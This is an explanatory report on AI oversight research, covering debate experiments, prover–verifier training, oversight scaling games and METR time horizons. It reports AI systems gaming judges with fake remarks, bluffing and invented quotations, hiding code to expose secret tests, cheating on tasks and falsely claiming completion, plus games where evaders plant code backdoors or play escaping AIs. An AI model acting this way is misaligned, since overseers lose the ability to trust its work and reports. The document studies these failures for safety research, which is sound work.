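This study tested accuracy on single sentences, most of which people could check on the web. The manager can't look up what will happen at this hospital on Monday. The nearest equivalent would be rehearsal results, which an assistant could show her without saying whether the plan is safe. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied less blindly on an AI if they had to decide for themselves before seeing its advice. The manager could likewise write down which steps worry her before she opens the AI's critique.

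### Training an AI to be easier to check

Developers can also change the work being judged. In a prover–verifier game, a prover model writes solutions and a weaker verifier model learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on school mathematics problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it.

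As training went on, people with little time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small verifier had judged those solutions during training. They got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method can also be used to make wrong work more convincing.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. A hospital might accept a slightly worse timetable in exchange for a plan that its staff can check, but a developer whose customers compare models by how many problems they solve would be harder to persuade. The training relied on problems with known answers, which school mathematics has and hospital migrations mostly don't. People only had to say whether a solution was right, so the experiment measured their accuracy and not their understanding, although they may well have found the clearer solutions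 easier to understand.

### Tools that investigate for the overseer

All these kinds of help start from something the overseer already has. Some researchers want to train specialised assistants to look for more evidence. These might read millions of records of an AI agent's actions, or search for requests that make a model give dangerous advice.

The idea relies on findings that are hard to discover but easy to confirm. If a person or another model can quickly confirm that a piece of advice is dangerous, developers can reward the assistant for each dangerous example it finds and let it practise on a huge scale. At the hospital, an assistant could run the dose conversion on 100,000 invented patients overnight and show the manager a two-year-old whose dose has nearly tripled. The manager would need only a minute to check that case, however long the search took.

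The method is less promising for flaws that even experts can't confirm, because developers can't reliably reward the assistant for finding them. They might be able to break such a finding into simpler ones that people can check, but this may not work for every judgement. Using the assistant's findings to train the planner is also risky, because the planner may learn to produce flaws that the assistant misses. If developers use the assistant only for occasional inspections, the planner has fewer chances to learn this, but the findings also improve the planner less.

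Researchers have suggested judging these assistants by how much the overseer understands about the AI system they investigated. She would work with the assistant for a while, then answer questions about that system. A good assistant should leave her with more accurate answers and fewer surprises. This would measure understanding more directly than the experiments on critiques and fact-checking.

*ExCritique* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. The paper describes a visual tool that helps people and AI criticise a model's explanations of its answers to questions about pictures. In a controlled study, the tool appeared to improve people's understanding of the model. But the manager needs to understand a particular piece of the model's work, which is different from understanding the model.

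A hospital could test for that kind of understanding. It could give one group of managers an AI's verdicts on a series of plans and another group only the evidence, then ask both to work out, without help, what would happen to a child's dose if step 90 ran after step 212 instead of before it. A manager who had only followed the verdicts would have to guess, while one who had understood the plan would see that the weights would still be there when step 212 needed them.

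## Does debate make overseers more accurate in experiments?

An opponent like Bob protects the manager only if he finds the flaw in a bad plan and convinces her of it. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by holding debates about questions with known answers and counting how often the judge picks the right one. Many compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback.

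### Debates about a text the judge hasn't read

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the early experiments, which used short stories. Two debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge hasn't read the story, but the debaters can show her certified quotations from it. She would be right half the time if she guessed, and also if she always believed the consultant, because it argues for the right answer half the time.

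*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments, in which debate made judges more accurate in some settings but not others. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could see the story the questions were about. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges in the same situation, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the judge see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't reliably beat asking the judge for an answer directly.

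Hiding a story from the judge is a poor way to simulate an AI that reasons better than she does. The debaters have read something she hasn't, but they may reason no better, and she could catch up by reading for half an hour. A genuine quotation from the story can also settle a dispute at once. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. They infer that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence for her rather than from helping her check an argument.

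The hospital's manager can read any page of the plan, but she could read both step 90 and step 212 and still not see that together they give a child the wrong dose. And if the AI relies on a pattern from thousands of earlier migrations, it can't quote a sentence that proves the pattern exists. The hidden-story experiments do resemble her situation in one way, because she has no time on Friday evening to read all 400 steps.

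### People judging scientific claims

Carro and colleagues ran the most detailed recent experiment with human judges, and withheld only the answer from them. They analysed 507 judgements by people recruited online, on ten subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each judge first chose between a true and a false statement. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. The judge then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again.

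| What the judges saw | Judges | Right before | Right after | Mean confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 and 68 |
| A consultancy session | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 and 73 |
| A debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 and 57 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), and judges changed their minds mostly in the right direction. Of the 54 judges who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, about two in five judges switched regardless of whether they started out right or wrong, which is roughly what we would expect if the consultant's arguments were unrelated to the truth. Consultancy also raised judges' confidence more than debate did.

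Still, 42.4% of the judges chose the wrong one of the two statements after the debate. With only 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval for the 57.6% accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, so this result alone doesn't show that they did better than guessing. The final gap of about nine points between the debate and consultancy groups could also be due to chance.

Other people in the study judged debates in the same way before discussing them in groups. With them included, the 324 judges improved from 48.5% to 58.6% (interval about 53% to 64%), so debate seems to have helped by around ten percentage points.

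That would be too little for the manager. If she were right about 58.6% of good plans and 58.6% of bad ones, her approval would multiply the odds that a plan is bad by 0.414/0.586, or 0.71. She would stop about 59% of bad plans, well short of the 82% she needed in the earlier high-stakes example, and would reject about 41% of good ones.

Judges' more confident judgements were more often right. After reading a debate, judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A hospital could therefore postpone any migration that its approver wasn't confident about. But raising the threshold to 85 barely improved accuracy, and only 28% of the judgements met it. The consultancy results also show that people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

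The last row of the table shows whether judges could apply what they learned to a different question. After the debate on American policy, for instance, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over, because these judges were about as accurate as those who answered the original question after a debate. However, their 58.4% accuracy was not significantly different from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests), so it is no evidence of transfer. The difference between the two debate groups could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

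There is also some doubt about the answer key, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no specialist verified them. They count it as true that 3D printing has enabled "the artificial fabrication of human organs". A specialist might dispute that, so some judges may have lost marks for being careful.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Before the debate, each judge also answered a general question about the subject, such as whether anyone has developed a supersonic aircraft. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges who answered the general question correctly, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who answered it incorrectly. Debate helped the second group more, but more than half of them still chose the false statement afterward.

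Rahman and colleagues had studied prior beliefs in 2025, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people already have firm opinions, and separated judges with mainstream beliefs from sceptics. According to Carro and colleagues, people improved less in Rahman's study than in theirs, though Rahman's judges started more accurate and so had less room to improve. Firmer opinions may also have made people harder to persuade, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell. For example, each of Carro's judges saw only one debate, so that earlier debates wouldn't affect their verdict.

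The manager, too, will come to the debate with an opinion. If she has spent six months telling her colleagues that the new system is safer, she is like a judge who has already answered the general question. Neither study tested people who had something to lose by changing their minds.

### Does it help to have several judges?

Carro and colleagues also sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The groups never met, but the researchers used answers they had already collected to calculate how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

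This is close to what probability theory predicts. If three judges are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 63% of the time. On the same assumption, it would take roughly 90 judges for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If the debate misleads most people on a question, though, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Discussing the debate in groups did not measurably improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before three to ten minutes of discussion and 62.2% after. A hospital might do better to have three people write down their verdicts separately than to hold a meeting.

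### AI systems as judges

Training an AI can require far more verdicts than people have time to give, so developers want weaker AI systems to judge many of the debates. Carro and colleagues tested several AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the others changed little.

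The larger AI judges probably knew many of the facts already from their training data, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did. Persuasive arguments could still lead them to abandon a correct answer. In panels of three copies of the same model, an outnumbered judge gave in during discussion 26% of the time when it was right, but only 18% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of seven that mixed different models and assigned personalities, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were wrong than when they were right, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

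Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their version, a proposer solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it had judged wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a computer could check every solution. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

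The experiment tested five pairs of a stronger and a weaker model. In three of them, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the gain came from rejecting bad work, which is the kind of improvement the manager needs. The judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

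The critic made no difference with the other two pairs. In those pairs, it was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. With only five pairs tested, Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at this and the judge verifies what the critic says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's later post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds maths problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

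They also found that further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, so this experiment supports the AI critiques in the previous section about as much as it supports debate. A longer exchange, like the one about step 212, may matter more when a judge can't run the program or check the puzzle herself.

### Training the debaters

In all the experiments so far with AI debaters, researchers instructed existing models to debate. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models. Training could make debaters better at exposing mistakes or at fooling the judge.

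*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant improvement in judges' accuracy, after earlier attempts had failed. It again used questions about long texts, and the debaters had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human rater. The team used the problems' known answers only for measurement, not to reward the model.

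In the version without debate, Alice wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and her reward was the share of votes in her favour. During training, her reward kept rising while her solutions got worse. She learned to add fake remarks from the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge also became careless, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

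With debate, a second copy of the model, Bob, criticised each solution before the judge voted, and his reward was the share of the votes that Alice didn't get. The judge's verdicts kept matching the true answers for much longer. Alice's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers.

Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. Without Bob, it peaked and then fell. Developers need an answer key to know when to stop training at the peak, and those training an AI to plan hospital migrations don't have one.

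However, this worked only because the team limited Bob's criticism to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the experiment. In early trials without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticism and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. A word limit also has a drawback, because a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

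Bob also never became the honest opponent the manager would want. In one version he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but his reward went up only when Alice lost, and by late in training he rarely conceded anything. Some of his objections were to steps Alice had skipped, but others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A Bob trained this way would object to nearly every migration plan, and the manager would have to tell fatal flaws from quibbles.

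Kenton and colleagues then made the judge weaker by allowing it fewer than 50 words and no private reasoning. Bob now easily swayed the judge by bluffing, inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the normal judge. Unlike in Elasky and colleagues' results, the extra round helped, which fits the idea that back-and-forth matters most when the judge can't check the work alone.

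In a separate test, the team rewarded Bob when the judge reached the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. Bob improved only slowly, although he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was his only task. Saunders and colleagues' model had a similar gap between recognising flaws and explaining them. This gap is a serious obstacle, because an opponent that detects the dosing error but can't convince the manager of it doesn't help her.

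Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, with less reassuring results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, so it had little mathematics left to learn. But their own early trials had similar results. Both studies suggest that a critic will exploit a weak judge if it can, and they differ mainly on how well developers can prevent this.

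Studies differ on whether the critic needs training. When Kenton and colleagues used a critic that didn't learn, debate did no better than having no critic. But a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, which imitated training by keeping the most successful of many attempts, found that improving the critic added little. If that finding holds, developers could use a fixed critic, which would have less opportunity to learn how to mislead.

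### Exploiting a human judge

People have weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the reasons human judgements may contain systematic errors.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four such weaknesses. They had language models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to add an anchor (an early claim meant to influence how readers judge what follows), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

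The rewriting moved judgements towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. All four techniques appeared to work, but the study was too small to confirm any one of them. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so an average piece of slanted writing might shift judgements less.

More importantly, the opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent never got to answer the slanted rhetoric, even though debate relies on the opponent to expose bad arguments. The experiment shows that slanted rhetoric persuades people when nobody answers it, which is less damaging to debate than the paper's title suggests.

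Judges also did better when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first. In that case 63% were right, compared with 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but that side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may just have been easier.

The 88 people who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This might mean warnings would help, although people answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has just decided against a side may be more likely to call it biased. Among those who explained their verdict, people who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest were right 46% of the time. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that people judge better from evidence than from somebody's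 conclusion, although physical evidence may have been more decisive in some stories.

### Does truth keep an advantage?

Irving and colleagues claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In Carro's debates with human judges, the true side won 58.6% of the verdicts across the 324 judges. Part of that advantage may come from the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, whose training discourages it from saying false things. For half of each debate, it had to argue against the side it could probably have identified as true. A model trained to lie might win as often with the false side as with the true one.

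A slanted style could also easily erase an advantage of this size. If it gained the false side 8.6 points in debates like Carro's, the true side's share would fall from 58.6% to 50%. The two experiments used different tasks, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the effects are similar in size. An honest debater could perhaps cancel the effect by adopting the same style, but the manager would then have to read two slanted arguments instead of one.

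A small advantage for honest answers is more useful for training an AI than for approving its plans. If honest answers win 59% of debates and dishonest ones 41%, an AI that trains on thousands of verdicts can still learn that honest answers win more often, even though no single verdict is reliable. This assumes that the AI can't predict which verdicts will be wrong. Arbital's account of informed oversight sets the same condition for the overseer's errors.

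Carro's results give reason to doubt that assumption. Among judges who began with a false general belief, the true side won only 44% of the time after the debate. An AI that learned from these judges would get more reward for confirming their belief than for correcting it. The group had only 45 people, so the actual rate could be slightly above half. Even so, an AI could exploit the same pattern wherever it is strong enough.

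According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win debates that split a claim into smaller and smaller ones. The theorems about debate don't cover such errors. Suppose, for example, that the manager would misjudge 5% of the bottom-level claims in an argument and Alice knows which. If Alice can steer the debate to any of 20 bottom-level claims, there is a 64% chance that the manager would misjudge at least one of them, compared with 5% if the debate ended at a random claim.

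Voudouris and colleagues propose juries of different kinds of people, who would be less likely to make the same mistake. A pharmacist, a nurse and a programmer would probably miss different problems in the hospital's plan, while three managers who all want the migration finished might miss the same ones. Carro's results with mixed panels of AI judges offer some support, but nobody in that experiment was searching for claims that a whole panel would get wrong.

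### Verdicts on plans

These experiments asked judges about stories, scientific facts, detective puzzles, mathematics problems, short programs and visual puzzles. Every question had a fixed answer before the debate began. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard only because people lacked specialised knowledge, and that none required long chains of reasoning or long-term planning. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research and judging the long records of coding agents among the tasks where debate is most needed, but they didn't test debate on either.

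A plan differs from these tasks because its result depends on what happens after approval. Alice and Bob could both argue honestly about whether the dispensing cabinets will reconnect by Monday, and both could be wrong. The programming problems come closest, since a program also does something when it runs, but it runs in seconds and a failed test harms nobody. Researchers could test something closer to the manager's decision by building a simulated hospital, having debaters argue over migration plans for it, and recording the judge's verdict before running each plan through a simulated month. None of these studies ran such a test, so we can infer little from their accuracy figures about how often debate would lead the manager to the right decision about her 400 steps.

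## Does assisted oversight keep pace as AI systems get stronger?

Even a simulated hospital would only show how well one overseer judges one AI's plans. When the manager next has to approve a migration, a stronger AI may have written the plan, and a stronger AI may also be helping her check it. Whether her approval protects patients better or worse than before will depend on whether the planning AI or the checking AI has improved faster.

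### Rating both sides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by treating oversight as a game between two AI systems, an evader that tries to get away with something and an overseer that tries to stop it.

They rated the players with Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. Only the difference between two scores matters. The overseer's chance of winning is

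1 / (1 + 10^((evader's score − overseer's score)/400)).

An overseer whose score equals the AI system's wins 50% of the time. One 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

Engels and colleagues gave each AI system one score as an overseer and another as an evader, based on its results in each role. They compared these with its general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI systems' answers, to see how much performance in each role improved as the general score rose.

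The researchers expected a system's skill at a game to rise with its general capability, except at the two extremes. A small improvement doesn't help a system that is too weak to play, and a system that already plays perfectly can't get better. They found this pattern in a simple game where players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and each tries to be the one to reach 21. Real oversight may have ceilings too. If the overseer reaches her ceiling before the AI reaches its own, she will fall behind as the AI keeps improving.

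### Four games

Engels and colleagues then tested 14 language models in games meant to resemble oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to vote out a secret killer who eliminates one of them each night. In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument and picks a side. In Backdoor Code, the evader alters a program so that it still passes its tests but fails on one secret input, and the overseer inspects the code. In Wargames, the evader plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the overseer plays the company's monitor, and another AI narrates the story and decides who won.

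| Game | Role that improves faster as general scores rise | Overseer's success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Evader | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

The success rates in the table assume that the overseer can use other AI systems as intermediate overseers where that helps.

In three of the four games, the overseer would win more often if both sides gained 100 points of general strength. But the success rates assume that the overseer's strength stays the same while the evader's rises to 400 points above it, and they fall further as the gap grows. In a post of the same title, three of the paper's authors write that the chance of success drops quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. The manager's own ability will hardly change from year to year, so she will fall behind unless her assistants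 improve.

Debate has the highest success rate, as Elasky and colleagues point out, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. If a judge were right 51.7% of the time about both good and bad plans, their approval would lower the odds that a plan is bad by only about 7%. The debaters' scores stayed flat as their general strength rose, which Engels and colleagues expected because debaters argue against each other. When both become more persuasive, their gains may largely cancel out.

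Backdoor Code most resembles the manager's problem with step 212, and it is also the game where the evader improves faster. However, stronger models did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models. The evader's advantage might therefore stop growing once every model can write a working backdoor.

### From games to hospital plans

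The models' general scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of at most 274 points, so the figures for a gap of 400 assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data. Engels and colleagues also told the models to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive in training may behave differently. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and playing the role of an AI that escapes is much easier than actually escaping.

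No people acted as overseers in the games. The manager has no Chatbot Arena score, so nobody can say how many points separate her from the AI that wrote the hospital's plan. We can't use the games to predict how often she would approve a bad plan. They do show that whether oversight keeps pace can differ between tasks, even for the same models, so a good trend in debates about facts wouldn't show that oversight also keeps pace for migration plans.

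The models were also weak by late-2026 standards, and it seems no one has published a replication with newer ones. The lines may have levelled off or crossed since then.

### A chain of overseers

If a gap of 500 points is too large for an overseer, splitting it into two steps of 250 might work. In nested oversight, a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which, if the oversight succeeds, becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For example, the manager might oversee a small assistant whose work she can check. That assistant would oversee a larger one, and the larger one would oversee the planner.

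Every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues' simplest case has equal steps, and each point of general strength adds one point to an AI's score in either role. Suppose that an AI's score as an overseer is *a* points higher than its score as an evader. With n steps, the chance that they all succeed is

[1 / (1 + 10^((gap/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

In one of their examples, the gap is 500 points and a = 200. With one step, the overseer is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With two steps, each overseer is only 50 points behind and wins 42.9% of the time, so both win 18% of the time. With three steps, each overseer is slightly ahead and wins 54.8% of the time, but all three win only 16% of the time, so two steps are best.

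The table applies the same formula to other values of a.

| Advantage of overseeing (a) | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 200 points | 15% | 18% | 16% | 11% |
| 600 points | 64% | 78% | 79% | 76% |

A chain helps a lot only when overseeing is already much easier than evading. When neither role has an advantage, Engels and colleagues prove that a single step works best, but it succeeds only 5% of the time in this example.

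Even 79% would be a poor safety record. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with American aviation, which aims for fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. The risk also recurs with each stronger planner. If each new planner needed its own chain and each chain had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all of them had worked would fall below half by the seventh planner (0.9⁷ = 0.48).

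The chain also depends on developers making each AI trustworthy enough to oversee the next one, which the games didn't test. After an overseer catches a backdoor, developers would still have to correct the behaviour of the AI that wrote it and confirm that the correction worked. Engels and colleagues measured single steps and multiplied the results, and they note that the steps of a real chain may affect each other.

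### How fast are the planners improving?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the planner's capability with time horizons. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that METR predicts the AI would complete half the time. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The Mythos Preview figure therefore doesn't show how far the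 trend had gone.

The GPT-5 figure comes from an older set of tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated the figures for 14 models on a larger set, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, so a rough comparison is still possible.

An AI with a long horizon can still be unreliable. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. To use this information, the manager would have to know which of these groups her migration belonged to.

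METR also counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task. AI systems are therefore learning to do work that is hard to divide up for an overseer, such as tracing how archiving the patients' weights at step 90 affects the doses at step 212.

Progress on real work looks slower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such company data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle, and that the gap is widening. METR acknowledges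 that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs.

If Naam is right, overseers have more time than METR's chart suggests. Still, in seven months OpenAI's figures doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. Progress may also be speeding up. A November 2026 METR report on Anthropic, described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI systems now do AI research.

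There seems to be no comparable series for overseers. One could measure the overseer's horizon each year as the longest plan that a person with the best available help judges correctly 80% of the time. Suppose the planner's horizon doubled every four months and the overseer's doubled every year. After two years, the planner's would have grown 64-fold and the overseer's fourfold. If both doubled every four months, the ratio between them would stay the same.

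METR's work shows that overseers can struggle even with help. AI systems and keyword searches flag suspicious test runs, and several people then check them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR's evaluators specialize in judging AI work, but they could not settle on a robust figure for the model's time horizon because the result depended so heavily on how they detected and treated the cheating.

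### Mistakes that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why review may get worse as AI systems do more of the work. It considers a chain in which each generation of AI produces the evidence that the next is safe, and argues that people could receive a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI in the chain is trying to deceive anyone.

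Their main reason is that training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a planner's drafts contain 50 obvious faults and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 in total. If training then eliminates exactly the faults they caught, 5 obvious and 40 subtle ones remain. The plans now have fewer than half as many faults, but the same reviewers catch only 28% of them, down from 55%.

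AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues describe an AI that designs a test for hidden scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who has spent years catching human mistakes may not think to check a file name. The chief pharmacist knows which mistakes tired pharmacists make, but an AI planner doesn't get tired and may make different ones.

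These mistakes are also likely to be correlated, because AI systems often share training data, methods or even weights. If ten AI reviewers each miss a fatal fault 30% of the time and their misses are independent, all ten miss it about six times in a million. But if their shared training leaves them unable to detect the same 10% of fatal faults, all ten miss a fault at least 10% of the time. In both cases, when all ten miss a fault, the manager sees ten favourable reviews.

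Bowkis and colleagues argue for this correlation but don't measure it. In Kim and colleagues' study of scientific reviews, two AI reviewers made overlapping criticisms much more often than two people did, which gives the correlation some support. But the study measured which problems reviewers raised, and reviewers who raise the same problems don't necessarily miss the same ones.

Decomposition and debate may not solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the smaller questions often still require judgement, and that somebody has to combine uncertain answers that may all depend on the same assumption. For example, ten research papers could each suggest that a new model is safe but all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, and someone who checked each paper separately might find nothing wrong.

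A chain adds another source of error if each AI learns from a stand-in for the overseer above it. The assistant might learn from a reward model that predicts people's ratings, and the next AI might learn to satisfy the assistant. Suppose each layer gives the same yes-or-no verdict as the layer above it 95% of the time, and the disagreements are independent. After five layers, the last verdict matches the manager's about 80% of the time. Agreement could be lower in practice, because an AI that gets more reward when the verdicts differ will learn to produce those cases.

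Some evidence suggests that AI models are more likely to misbehave on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The developers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to spot. The tests show that current models sometimes present failed work as a success, but not that reviewers are getting worse at noticing it.

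Scientists in many fields eventually correct mistakes of this kind. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can rely on this process with very capable AI, because they may deploy a dangerous system before they discover the mistake. The hospital has a smaller version of this problem if it discovers what is wrong with step 212 only after a child is injured.

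### When the overseer loses practice

The manager's own contribution may also shrink. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI can erode the abilities that oversight requires. They cite studies in which people lost skills, became less vigilant, or got worse at recognising when something looked abnormal. People who delegate the difficult parts of their work get less practice at looking for evidence and considering alternatives. Those who start their careers with AI may never acquire these skills.

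Mitchell and colleagues report that even experts rely too much on AI, especially when they work slightly outside their field, as when a skilled programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. They also cite research on experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. At the hospital, a pharmacist might be most likely to trust the AI about the data transfers that supply her doses.

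But a better assistant can make up for a less skilled overseer. Suppose an assistant misses 10% of fatal faults and the manager notices half of those, so 5% get through. If she loses practice and notices only a fifth, 8% get through. But if the assistant has meanwhile improved and misses only 4%, the share falls to about 3%, so patients are safer even though the manager understands less.

The manager's loss of skill would matter when the assistant failed in an unexpected way. If a new catalogue format made the assistant miss half of all fatal faults, 25% of all fatal faults would get past the manager with her old skill and 40% with her reduced skill. The hospital keeps a human approver partly for such cases, but she gets little practice at handling them when the assistant rarely fails.

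### Why help could keep up

Christiano expects that whatever improves the planner will also improve the supervisor, since both can share the same abilities. The best evidence for this comes from tests in which a stronger model helps a weaker one to judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped their three most capable pairs of models. In one pair, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5%, yet a critic raised the judge's score by 14 points. So a judge can benefit from help with problems that it mostly can't solve, at least when a proposed answer can be checked against examples.

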